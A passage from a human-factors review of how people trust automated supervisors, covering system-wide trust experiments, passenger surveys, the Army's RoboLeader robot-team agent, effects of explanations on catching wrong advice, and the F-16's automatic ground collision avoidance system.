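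Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges and made one aid 70 per cent reliable and the other seven perfect, a smaller share of unreliable aids than in the experiments above. Both misses and false alarms by the unreliable aid reduced trust in the other seven, measured by both compliance and reliance, and false alarms reduced it more. In the 2014 experiments, by contrast, only misses lowered trust in the automation. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark also published a journal article from the same line of work in 2013.

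The effect also appears with machines more capable than gauge aids. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) reports that in a drone simulation, one inaccurate drone out of four made people rate the accurate ones as less trustworthy and check their work more. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment of this kind, with 161 students, in more detail. Each drone labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy, and the students could accept the label or spend up to 2.5 seconds looking at the picture. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one was right only 70 per cent of the time. Half of the students knew each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response.

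Students who had one bad drone and weren't told when a label was wrong had little chance to single it out, and they trusted all four drones about equally. Students who were told rated the bad drone lower than the rest, but their performance with the good drones still suffered. People may therefore be able to identify the faulty machine and still act as if the others were faulty too. This effect might not show up in trust ratings, which the 2014 experiments mostly relied on.

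People have some reason to generalise from one machine to others that are identical. If one of eight aids from the same maker proves faulty, the others are more likely to share the defect, at least until they have a record of their own. Lopez and colleagues describe an attempt to weaken this inference by using four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. People still trusted or distrusted the drones as a group, perhaps because they saw each one as just another drone.

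### When people keep the components apart

Early studies found the opposite pattern. In experiments in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each controlled automatically or by hand. One subsystem sometimes failed. People trusted it less, but they did not necessarily lose trust in the other two.

Lopez and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The pasteurisation experiments lasted several days, so people could learn what each subsystem did, while most later experiments lasted about an hour or less. Many later experiments also imposed time pressure or a second task, which may have left people too busy to judge each subsystem separately. Participants in the 2014 experiments used the systems only briefly and had two tasks to do. These conditions usually go with system-wide trust, so it is more surprising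 that distrust did not spread from the automation to the alert system.

Their own experiment tested whether voices help people tell components apart. Eighty-two students used a simulated phone application to set the lights in four rooms, by hand or through an automated assistant. Half heard one voice for all four rooms, while the rest had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. Every room worked perfectly for 12 trials, and then the living room worked only 60 per cent of the time for the next 48.

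With four voices, trust in the living room fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and trust in the other rooms barely changed. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to between 63 and 68. Lopez and colleagues treat this as system-wide trust because the fault in one component changed the ratings of the others, though it raised those ratings rather than spreading distrust. The other rooms may have seemed better by comparison with the faulty one, or the students may have needed more than 12 trials to learn that those rooms were reliable. The number of voices did not affect how often the students used each assistant.

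### Passengers who hear of a single fault

In a series of surveys, people read about a flight or a drive and rated their trust in its parts from −3 to +3. Winter, Rice and Reid (2014), in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had announced there was no emergency. They trusted the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screens less than the other respondents did (partial eta squared = 0.09, p = .003).

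Rice and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans. They also ran a second version with 120 participants, in which a rental car's low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.37 for the flight and 0.33 for the car. These figures overstate the spread of distrust because they include ratings of the device that had failed. In both surveys, the drop in trust varied greatly between devices.

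Mehta and Rice (2016), in *System Wide Trust*, asked 392 people, half in the United States and half in India, to rate their trust in five devices and five kinds of people, including the pilot, the mechanics and the airline's chief executive. A mistaken drop of the oxygen masks lowered trust overall, with a partial eta squared of 0.21. The effect was nearly as large, at 0.18, without the ratings of the masks themselves. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, then asked 400 people about a flight on which the pilot descended by mistake. The effect on trust was similar, with a partial eta squared of 0.21, and 0.19 without the ratings of the pilot.

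The table shows the correlation between reading about the fault and trust in everyone and everything else on the flight. A value of −1 would mean that the fault fully determined the ratings, and a value of 0 would mean that it had no effect.

| | Trust in devices | Trust in crew and management |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks drop by mistake, American respondents | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Oxygen masks drop by mistake, Indian respondents | −0.35 | −0.32 |
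| Pilot descends by mistake, American respondents | −0.48 | −0.55 |
| Pilot descends by mistake, Indian respondents | −0.26 | −0.36 |

These surveys bear on the comparison with a human supervisor, since a pilot supervises the aircraft's automation. Distrust spread from the pilot to the devices, and from a device to the people nearly as much as to other devices. This suggests that people's trust in someone in charge isn't well protected from the failures of the machines that person supervises. But the surveys can't show how the pilot's rating would change over a series of faults, and the passengers may have blamed the crew for poor maintenance.

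Passengers could reasonably blame the airline when an oxygen mask drops by mistake, because the fault is some evidence of careless maintenance, which would affect the landing gear too. In both flight surveys with American and Indian respondents, ratings of how people felt about the flight accounted statistically for most of the effect on trust, which suggests that emotion explains the effect better than this reasoning does. But someone who thinks an aircraft is badly maintained will also feel bad about flying in it, so the feelings may result from the judgement about maintenance.

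These respondents all reacted to a short text, and none had to decide whether to rely on anything. The surveys show that a single fault can change people's stated opinion of a whole aircraft, but they are weaker evidence about an operator who has used a machine for months.

### Why distrust might pass in only one direction

The experiments with neighbouring aids and the 2014 experiments seem to conflict. If people treat separate machines as one, a failure of the automation should lower trust in the alert system, just as one bad gauge aid lowers trust in the next. According to the human-supervisor hypothesis, people extend their distrust of one machine to others of equal rank but not to the machine that supervises them, which would resolve the conflict.

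The role of the machines may matter for a different reason. The behaviour of one aid gives no direct evidence about its neighbours, so an operator who hears a false alarm from one gauge can only guess about the rest. A supervisor and the system it watches do provide evidence about each other, because each failure of the automation tests the alert system. A correct alert is a success for the alert system, while a missed alert lets the failure run its course. An operator who pays attention to these events will lose trust in the automation after misses and keep trusting an alert system that catches failures, which is the pattern in the 2014 results. The same reasoning explains why false alarms spread distrust between gauges but not from the alert system to the automation.

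The two sets of results may also be compatible. The gauge experiments compared a perfect aid with a faulty one, while the 2014 experiments compared automation that failed often with automation that failed more often. Distrust may have spread in both directions in the 2014 experiments, which may have had too few participants to detect it in one direction.

### Experiments from 2026

In the closest recent tests, an AI system supervises a person. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. The adviser either worked well or failed to notice an invalid course. Some participants had a session with no AI. In other sessions, either the adviser asked an AI to check the schedule, or the AI monitored the conversation and flagged problems itself. Every final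 schedule was correct.

Errors lowered trust in the adviser even when the AI caught them. Trust in the AI stayed about the same, even after it caught the errors. In a medical version, reported in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), Kim, Daneshi and colleagues asked 166 people to imagine themselves as patients and watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. The technician's errors again lowered trust in the technician, but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the two as a team.

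This matches the 2014 finding that failures of the supervised party leave trust in the supervisor intact, and it comes from larger samples. But only about two-thirds of each sample had an AI to rate, and a non-significant effect doesn't prove that there is no effect. The AI also caught every error in both experiments, so they don't show how a missed error affects trust in the supervised party. And a technician, unlike an automated steering system, is human, which is the difference the human-supervisor hypothesis is about. People may separate their trust in a person and a machine more easily than their trust in two machines.

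Some other findings suggest that people do spread blame more readily among machines. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 paper on how people decide what to delegate to AI, reviews earlier work on a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. It also describes a study in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more than they extended it to other people after seeing a person do the same.

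AI models can show both patterns when they take the operator's place. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that some models checked a teammate more after it failed, while others also increased their checks on teammates that had never failed. Several failures close together left much more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out. The spacing of failures could matter for human operators too, but none of the 2014 conditions varied it.

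No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the 2014 setup, in which a human operator uses one machine that does the task and a second that monitors the first.

### A design that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep both machines and their errors the same and change only the relationship between them. All participants would drive a simulated car with automated steering and the same warning system, which would monitor the steering for half of them and the tyre pressure for the other half. If distrust spreads only because the machines are in the same car, the two groups should respond alike.

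| Explanation | Effect of steering failures on trust in the warning system | Effect of missed warnings on trust in the steering | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-wide trust | Trust falls | Trust falls | Little, as long as both machines are in the car |
| Trust as in a human supervisor | Trust falls slowly, if at all | Trust falls | Presenting the warning system as a supervisor |
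| Judgement from each machine's record | Trust holds or rises if the warnings are correct | Trust falls only if misses make failures worse | Whether the warning system watches the steering |
| Judgement of the pair | Trust falls if the car becomes less safe | Trust falls if the car becomes less safe | Asking about each machine and about the pair |

A new experiment would need some participants whose steering never fails, a condition the 2014 experiments lacked. To test the effect of missed warnings, the researchers should compare drivers who experience the same number of steering failures, because the system can miss a warning only when the steering fails. They should also keep the damage equal, for example by having the simulation return the car to its lane after two seconds whether or not the warning sounds. Extra damage from missed warnings then couldn't explain any remaining loss of trust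 in the steering.

Testing the human-supervisor hypothesis requires one more comparison, in which some participants read that the device is in charge of the steering and responsible for its performance, and others read that it is a camera with a threshold. The device would behave the same way for both groups. If the description makes no difference to participants' trust in the device, its role as supervisor probably isn't what protects that trust.

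The drivers should rate the steering, the warning system and the car as a whole after every failure. Eye tracking would show whether they watch the road more after a missed warning, as Maehigashi and colleagues supposed. It would also identify people who rate the machines separately but treat them as one, as the students with the four drones did.

A study would need to test both directions with equal sensitivity, either by having each driver experience every pattern of errors or by using a separate group for each pattern. With separate groups, it would need about 100 people in each, roughly five times as many as in 2014, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

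## Experiments with an agent that manages a team of robots

In the 2014 experiments on trust, the alert system reported failures and left the response to the operator. RoboLeader, the Army's robot-team agent, also plans a response. In some versions it carries out part of the work, such as keeping vehicles the right distance apart. Experiments with RoboLeader therefore test more of what an automated supervisor is meant to do.

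The experiments measured four outcomes, and an agent can improve one without improving the others:

- **Task performance** is how well the job gets done, such as how many hidden bombs the person finds.
- **Workload** is how demanding the person finds the job. Participants filled in NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration.
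- **Situation awareness** is whether the person knows what is happening, understands it and can tell what is likely to happen next. Participants answered questions about the mission while it was under way.
- **Error detection** is whether the person notices when the agent is wrong.

Most experiments used the same simulator, which displayed a map, messages and video from the vehicles on one screen. The participants were students and other volunteers from around Orlando, Florida, who learned the job in an hour or an hour and a half. Most samples had between 28 and 60 people. Mistakes put nobody in danger. The results are therefore a better guide to how beginners use such an agent than to how experienced soldiers would use it in combat.

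### Faster missions but no more targets

In the 2010 experiment by Chen and colleagues, 30 people searched a simulated town for ten armed insurgents and ten improvised bombs. The robots couldn't recognise targets, so participants had to spot them in the video feeds. Six events in each scenario required changing a robot's route. The robots discovered three of these events themselves, and the other three appeared in intelligence reports.

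One group had to notice each event and plan a new route, while the other received suggested routes from RoboLeader. Everyone completed one scenario with four robots and one with eight.

| | Four robots, no agent | Four robots, RoboLeader | Eight robots, no agent | Eight robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 20 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| Workload | 67.4 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 67.1 |
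| Situation awareness score | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Scenarios took 20.7 minutes on average with RoboLeader and 23.8 without it, a reduction of 13 per cent. None of the differences in the table between people with and without the agent was statistically significant.

The number of robots mattered much more. With eight robots, participants found about three fewer targets, knew less about the state of the mission and reported a higher workload, whether or not they had RoboLeader. RoboLeader took over much of the route planning, but it did not help people watch the video feed that each extra robot added.

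Participants had to click on a small video to enlarge it, and those with RoboLeader did this less often. Chen and colleagues called this complacency, but the videos were for finding targets, not for checking the agent's routes. Missions with RoboLeader were also shorter, which left less time for clicking, and people who clicked more did not find significantly more targets. RoboLeader clearly changed how people searched, but the experiment did not show whether they trusted it too much, because it did not measure whether they would have caught a bad route.

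### Surrounding a moving target

RoboLeader had a larger effect on performance when the robots had to work together. In an experiment reported in 2011, Chen and colleagues had 28 people use four ground robots to surround a slowly moving truck while looking for insurgents in the robots' video feeds. A drone supplied the truck's position.

Each participant tried four arrangements. In the manual one, they set every point on every robot's route. In two others, they chose each robot's destination and RoboLeader planned the route. One of these two also displayed how well the robots were closing in. In the fully automated one, RoboLeader also recommended the destinations, and participants could accept, change or reject its plans.

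| | Participants who surrounded the truck |
|---|---|
| Manual | 63% |
| RoboLeader plans routes, no extra display | 96% |
| RoboLeader plans routes, with the display | 86% |
| RoboLeader recommends destinations and routes | 86% |

The three arrangements with RoboLeader averaged 89 per cent, significantly higher than the manual figure. The differences among the three are too small to mean much, since ten percentage points corresponds to only about three people.

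Chen and colleagues concluded that full automation was the most effective because it produced the best average score for blocking the truck's escape. But RoboLeader's software calculated this score from the number of escape routes that had a robot assigned, and its planner assigns robots to escape routes, so the measure was biased towards full automation. The share of people who succeeded was no higher with full automation than when the operator chose the destinations.

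Participants found between 61 and 64 per cent of the insurgents in every arrangement, and their situation awareness did not differ either. Workload averaged 58.4 with RoboLeader and 63.9 without it, a difference that was significant only when the three arrangements with RoboLeader were combined. As in 2010, the agent improved performance on the task it was designed for, but participants did not use the effort it saved to do better at the other task.

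The truck moved at about three miles per hour, which made it fairly easy to catch without RoboLeader's help. Chen and colleagues expect RoboLeader to be more useful against a faster target. That seems likely for planning routes, but the operator would also have less time to judge whether a plan was good.

### Advice prone to misses or false alarms

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) deliberately made RoboLeader's advice unreliable in the next experiment, reported in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*. Participants managed four robots with the agent, which was either 60 or 90 per cent reliable and prone to either misses or false alarms. They also looked for targets, answered messages and watched gauges. In some conditions, friendly soldiers made the scene more crowded.

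Here a false alarm is a recommendation to change a route unnecessarily, and a miss is a failure to recommend a change when a robot needs one. The type of error affected target detection, route changes and situation awareness, which all require people to scan the screen. Chen and colleagues add that misses harmed the task of finding a safe route more than false alarms did.

This fits the idea that misses mainly harm operators who assume that no alert means no problem. An operator can catch a false alarm by checking one recommendation against the map, but catching a miss requires continually comparing every robot's route with every new report, which is the work RoboLeader was supposed to take over. Misses are not necessarily worse for every task, however, because a false alarm makes the operator stop and look at a route, which takes time away from the video feeds.

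In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny found that people with higher spatial ability did better at finding targets and changing routes. Attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks, mattered more for the secondary tasks of answering messages and watching gauges. People who find it hard to divide their attention may therefore keep up with the main task by neglecting the secondary ones. A test that measured only the main task would miss much of this decline in performance.

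Attentional control may also determine which kind of error is worse. In a 2009 study by Chen and Terrence, cited by Chen and colleagues, participants used an aid that pointed out targets. People with low attentional control did better than those with high control when the aid was prone to false alarms, and worse when it was prone to misses. One possible reason is that people who struggle to do two things at once rely more on the aid, so they benefit when it reports almost every target but are hurt more when it misses some.

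Chen and Barnes also published a journal article on imperfect automation in 2012. According to the summary by Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, people with higher spatial ability scanned the robots' videos faster, found more targets and had better situation awareness. RoboLeader did not appear to change perceived workload.

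### How much autonomy helps

Wright and colleagues then tested how much of a job RoboLeader should take over. Thirty people each commanded a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. They had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart, change the route when a hazard appeared and watch for armed people and vehicles on all sides.

Each participant did this once without RoboLeader, once with RoboLeader managing the distances, and once with it also suggesting new routes. RoboLeader changed the route only if the participant approved the suggestion.

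| | No agent | RoboLeader manages distances | RoboLeader manages distances and suggests routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False reports of a threat | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

People detected significantly more threats with RoboLeader than without it, but almost all the benefit came from managing the distances, a routine control task like cruise control that doesn't require the agent to judge anybody's plan. Suggesting routes is closer to a supervisor's work, and it lowered workload further but didn't increase the number of threats detected. The differences in situation awareness were not significant.

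Even the reduction in workload is uncertain. Participants reported a lower workload when RoboLeader also suggested routes, but their blink rate and number of eye fixations hardly changed. Wright and colleagues suggest that participants may have been less engaged, or even bored, rather than less burdened. The difference is important for a person who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes, but a questionnaire can't easily detect it.

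The effect of autonomy also differed between operators. The researchers divided participants into two groups of 15 by their scores on a test of spatial orientation, which measures how well people work out directions from another viewpoint. People with low scores detected more threats with each increase in autonomy, while those with high scores did best when RoboLeader managed only the distances. At the highest level of autonomy, when RoboLeader also suggested routes, the high scorers' performance fell to about the level of the other group, though it was still better than with no agent.

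Without RoboLeader, people with high scores answered 84 per cent of the situation awareness questions correctly, and those with low scores answered 57 per cent correctly. RoboLeader raised the low scorers' awareness but did not help the high scorers, who had less room to improve. Chen, Quinn and colleagues (2013) report the same trend in *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control*.

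Wright and colleagues think that the automated tasks no longer held the full attention of the more skilled operators. The eye-tracking data give this limited support, because the group that did worse had only 15 people. They also say that people with high attentional control benefited from greater autonomy while those with low control did not. Their evidence is mainly pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. Pupils shrank as autonomy increased in people with high control but not in the others, but the difference between the groups' patterns was not statistically significant.

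Participants spent at most 0.3 per cent of their time looking at the message panel. When they were busy, they relied on colour-coded symbols on the map instead. People may therefore not read an agent's explanations if they appear in a text panel.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

An operator who sees only a recommendation has little to check it against. Designers hope that transparency, the degree to which a system displays its reasoning, plans and uncertainty, will help people decide when to follow advice. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, which reports two experiments with 60 people each. They used a model of transparency that covers what the agent is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen, and their experiments concentrated on the agent's reasons.

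Participants again led a convoy of three vehicles. On each of three missions, RoboLeader recommended six route changes, two of which were wrong. The map showed possible hazards, and a commander reported by message whether there was real danger. Participants therefore had enough information to make the right decision without RoboLeader.

The researchers divided the participants in each experiment into three groups of 20. The first group received only the recommendation. The second also received the reason for it, such as "due to Potential IED" (a possible improvised bomb). The third received the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report behind the reason, such as one hour or six hours.

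In the first experiment, participants had information only about hazards on the current route. In the second, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and RoboLeader's explanations listed every hazard with its weight in the decision (high, medium or low).

The table includes a rough measure of sensitivity, calculated from the published group averages in the same way as d′ for an alarm. A higher figure means people were better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

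| Experiment | What RoboLeader displayed | Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | Correct advice rejected, out of 12 | Sensitivity | Trust, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 58.6 |
| First | With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 54.4 |
| First | With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 61.6 |
| Second | Recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 51.0 |
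| Second | With the reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 51.8 |
| Second | With the reasons and their ages | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, people who received no reasons for the recommendations accepted more than half of the wrong ones. A short reason cut this to about 20 per cent, and adding the age of the report raised it to 44 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant. Eight people accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those eight had received no reasons.

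Giving a reason for a recommendation probably helps because the operator then knows what to check. For example, RoboLeader might recommend a detour around a suspected bomb just after the commander has reported that the bomb is no longer a danger. An operator who sees only "change route" may assume that RoboLeader has found something else. If the message also mentions the bomb, the operator can connect it to the commander's report and reject the detour.

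The age of the report is harder to use. A six-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date, or the bomb might still be there. Wright and colleagues did not tell participants how to weigh a report's age, and they argue that this ambiguity led people to defer to the agent. They also considered whether the extra information overloaded people, but that seems unlikely in the first experiment. The age added only a few characters, and people did not take significantly longer to decide or report significantly higher mental demand.

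The experiment can't rule out another explanation, that a precise time made the advice seem better founded, so people accepted more of it. The group that saw the ages also trusted RoboLeader significantly more than the group that saw only the reasons. A later study could separate the two explanations by giving participants a clear rule, such as ignoring reports more than four hours old. If ambiguity is the problem, the rule should remove most of the harm.

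### Why accepting wrong advice is not always complacency

Wright and colleagues measured complacency by how many wrong recommendations participants accepted. But in the first experiment, they had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. Accepting a needless detour therefore put the convoy at no extra risk, and a cautious person might have accepted every recommendation on purpose. So a high number of acceptances isn't enough to show that people had stopped thinking. The assurance can't explain the differences between the groups, though, since all three received it.

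The second experiment shows why both kinds of error should be measured. With hazards on both routes displayed, people who received no reasons accepted only one in six wrong recommendations, compared with more than three in six in the first experiment. But they also rejected 31 per cent of the correct recommendations, up from 7 per cent. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, hardly changed, and they made slightly fewer correct decisions overall, 13.2 out of 18 compared with 14.1.

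The extra information on the map therefore seems to have moved people's threshold, in the terms used for alarms, making them more willing to refuse advice but not much better at judging it. The comparison is inexact because it is between different groups of people who made somewhat different decisions, but counting only the wrong advice that people accepted would hide the change completely.

Reasons made little difference in the second experiment. People accepted slightly more wrong advice when RoboLeader displayed the ages of the reports, but the increase was not significant. Perhaps the map already showed most of what the reasons could add. The reasons were also much longer, with several hazards and weights to read instead of a single phrase. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

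The other outcomes did not track error detection. In the first experiment, people who saw the ages of the reports were more aware of their surroundings than those who saw only the reasons, but they accepted more wrong advice. Wright and colleagues suspect that this group watched the surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. In the second experiment, participants with the fullest explanations detected 40 threats and those who saw only the reasons detected 48, a borderline significant difference. Overall workload did not differ significantly among the groups in either experiment.

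Trust was a particularly poor guide to which version of RoboLeader worked best. In the first experiment, the group that made the best decisions trusted RoboLeader least and found it least usable. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so the lower trust may reflect better calibration. A company that chose a version by these ratings would have rejected the one that helped users catch the most mistakes.

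Several features of these experiments limit how far their results apply to real operations. RoboLeader was wrong far more often than most organisations would accept. Every wrong recommendation proposed an action, so the experiments did not test whether people notice when the agent fails to recommend a necessary one. Once participants acknowledged a recommendation, the simulation paused until they decided, so thinking about it took no time away from their other tasks. There was also no group without RoboLeader, so the experiments compare explanations but can't show whether having the agent was better than not having it.

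The researchers also dismissed five people who fell asleep during the sessions. This was reasonable, but because the study was about inattention, it meant that the results left out the most extreme lapses.

### What happens after people see a mistake

An agent's reasons can help a person refuse its bad advice, but they may do little for trust once the person has seen the agent fail. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes an experiment in which people watched simulated soldiers and a small robot move through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, while the robot sometimes misunderstood what was happening and did the wrong thing. The robot always explained its actions, and in some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

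People who saw the robot make a mistake trusted it less and expected it to be less reliable, no matter how much of its reasoning it displayed. Their ratings of its reliability improved slowly if it made no more mistakes. For the rest of the experiment, they remained less confident in their own ratings than people who never saw a mistake. However, displaying more reasoning increased trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

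This robot was a member of the squad and did not supervise other machines. The participants only watched and gave ratings, so the results don't show whether the extra reasoning would have helped them prevent a mistake. The results are compatible with the RoboLeader findings, because an explanation can improve a decision about a single piece of advice without repairing trust after a failure.

### Which operators benefit

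Spatial ability was the most consistent predictor of performance in these experiments. In 2010, people who scored higher on spatial ability found more insurgents and bombs. In both experiments on reasoning, scores on a test of comparing rotated cubes predicted how many threats people found. But spatial ability made no significant difference to target detection in the truck chase.

People with better spatial ability also seemed to benefit more from RoboLeader's explanations, although designers might expect explanations to help weaker operators most. In the first experiment on reasoning, people who were good at the cube test made better route decisions than the others when RoboLeader displayed its reasons, but not when it displayed no reasons or also showed how old each reason was. In the second, people with good spatial orientation understood the situation better than the others only when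 RoboLeader displayed its reasons.

The effect of attentional control is less certain, partly because the experimenters measured it by asking people how well they could concentrate and switch tasks. People who rated themselves highly reported a lower workload in the 2010 experiment and made somewhat better route decisions in the second experiment on reasoning. Some of this may reflect confidence, since people who say they concentrate well may also be reluctant to call a task hard.

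Experience with video games helped in some conditions. Without RoboLeader, 70 per cent of frequent players surrounded the moving truck, compared with 43 per cent of the others, though the second group had only about seven people. Frequent players also had better situation awareness in that study, as did frequent players of action games in the convoy study. The simulator resembles a video game, so the advantage might be smaller with real vehicles.

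Wright and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire meant to measure a general tendency towards complacency. Scores predicted nothing important in the first experiment on reasoning. In the second, high scorers caught fewer wrong recommendations than low scorers when RoboLeader gave reasons. But high scorers also rejected more correct recommendations and trusted the agent less, the opposite of what we would expect from complacent people. The questionnaire may have identified people who had difficulty judging the advice rather than people who trusted it too readily.

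These comparisons call for caution because there were dozens of them, and some would reach statistical significance by chance. The researchers also often split people at the middle score, which puts two people with nearly identical abilities in different groups. The convoy study suggests that designers should match the level of autonomy to the operator's skill. That idea is worth testing, but it would be premature to assign operators to different versions of an agent based on a spatial test.

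### Directing the operator's attention

RoboLeader helps decide where the robots should go, but the operator still decides which robot to watch. Another kind of automated supervisor helps with that choice. For example, it can draw the operator's attention to the video from a robot that has stopped moving. This addresses a problem that RoboLeader did not solve in 2010, when people with eight robots found fewer targets than people with four.

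Chien and colleagues (2012) treated the problem as scheduling, or deciding which robot should get the operator's attention next. Crandall and colleagues (2011) compared how operators divide their attention among robots with how they should divide it. They concluded that a system that manages the operator's attention should guide it rather than dictate it.

A schedule can save an operator time choosing among many robots, but its advantage depends on whether the automated supervisor can identify the robot that matters most. Suppose it directs the operator to a robot stuck behind a wall while an armed man walks past another robot's camera. If the robots can't recognise targets, as in the RoboLeader experiments, the supervisor has no basis for switching to the second video. A system that guides attention would highlight the stuck robot but let the operator keep watching the armed man, while one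 that dictates attention would not allow that choice.

Guidance can fail too, because the operator can ignore a good suggestion or follow a bad one. In the first experiment on reasoning, people who saw only a recommendation accepted most of the wrong ones, while a few words of explanation helped people reject them. To reduce this risk, a supervisor that highlights a robot could add a short reason, such as "stopped for 40 seconds", which the operator can check at a glance.

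Highlights and explanations don't help when the automated supervisor fails to detect that a robot is in trouble. The operator may miss the problem too, because highlights may lead the operator to stop looking at the other robots, and a mandatory schedule may leave no time to check them. A designer could therefore reserve time for the operator to look through all the videos, including those of robots that appear to be working well.

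## Supervisors that can take or reassign control

RoboLeader, the robot-team agent, suggested new routes and waited for the operator to approve them. Other automated supervisors act without waiting for approval. When an aircraft pulls up or a car brakes by itself, the pilot or driver can't check the decision beforehand and may have no time to reverse it.

When a supervisor can take control, the operator has to decide in advance whether to trust it, mainly by choosing whether to leave it switched on. An operator who receives an alert can look at the road or the gauge before responding, but this kind of supervisor doesn't wait for a response. Researchers therefore have little compliance to measure, and can instead study whether operators switch the supervisor off, resist it when it acts, or take more risks because it is there.

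Operators also have little experience on which to base this trust. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour of the Driver?* (Inagaki, 2011) compares adaptive cruise control, which drivers see working every day, with automatic emergency braking, which an ordinary driver rarely sees. Emergency braking is also over within seconds, too soon for the driver to judge it and intervene.

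### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back.

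Auto-GCAS supervises the flight path whether a pilot or an autopilot is flying. It is an automated supervisor in the strict sense when it supervises an autopilot. When a pilot is flying by hand, it supervises a person, so studies of pilots' trust in it mostly concern their willingness to let a machine overrule them. The distinction may soon matter more. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports on aircraft modified so that AI agents can fly them. With Auto-GCAS on board, it would supervise the AI agent while a pilot sat in the cockpit.

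*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how Auto-GCAS takes control of an aircraft. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with a profile of the ground ahead. If the comparison shows a threat, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Auto-GCAS therefore monitors, predicts and controls. It is a working example of runtime assurance, in which a simple backup manoeuvre replaces a dangerous command.

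The wait is deliberate. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and many pilots switched them off because of needless warnings. Warnings were also useless to an unconscious pilot. A review in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed, even though many ground warning systems had been added.

To find out when a recovery would seem too early, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Across flight conditions, the results fitted a single rule that pilots would accept an aggressive recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.

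Earlier efforts defined a nuisance by height above the ground rather than by time. A simplified calculation shows the problem with using height. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second towards flat ground, and its pull-up reaches 5 g instantly.

| Angle of dive | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before it | Greatest height at which a pilot would accept a recovery |
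|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 134 m | 150 m | 284 m |
| 60 degrees | 480 m | 260 m | 740 m |

No fixed height suits both dives. A recovery that always began at 480 metres would barely save the aircraft in the steep dive and would annoy the pilot in the shallow one. If it always began at 284 metres, the aircraft in the steep dive would hit the ground.

The 1.5 seconds must also allow for every error in the map, the sensors and the model of the pull-up. If these errors required a larger margin, the designers would have to choose between needless recoveries and missed crashes. Their principles favour avoiding needless recoveries, because they rank doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding a collision third. Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it prevents no crashes while it is off.

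### What pilots said, and how many it has saved

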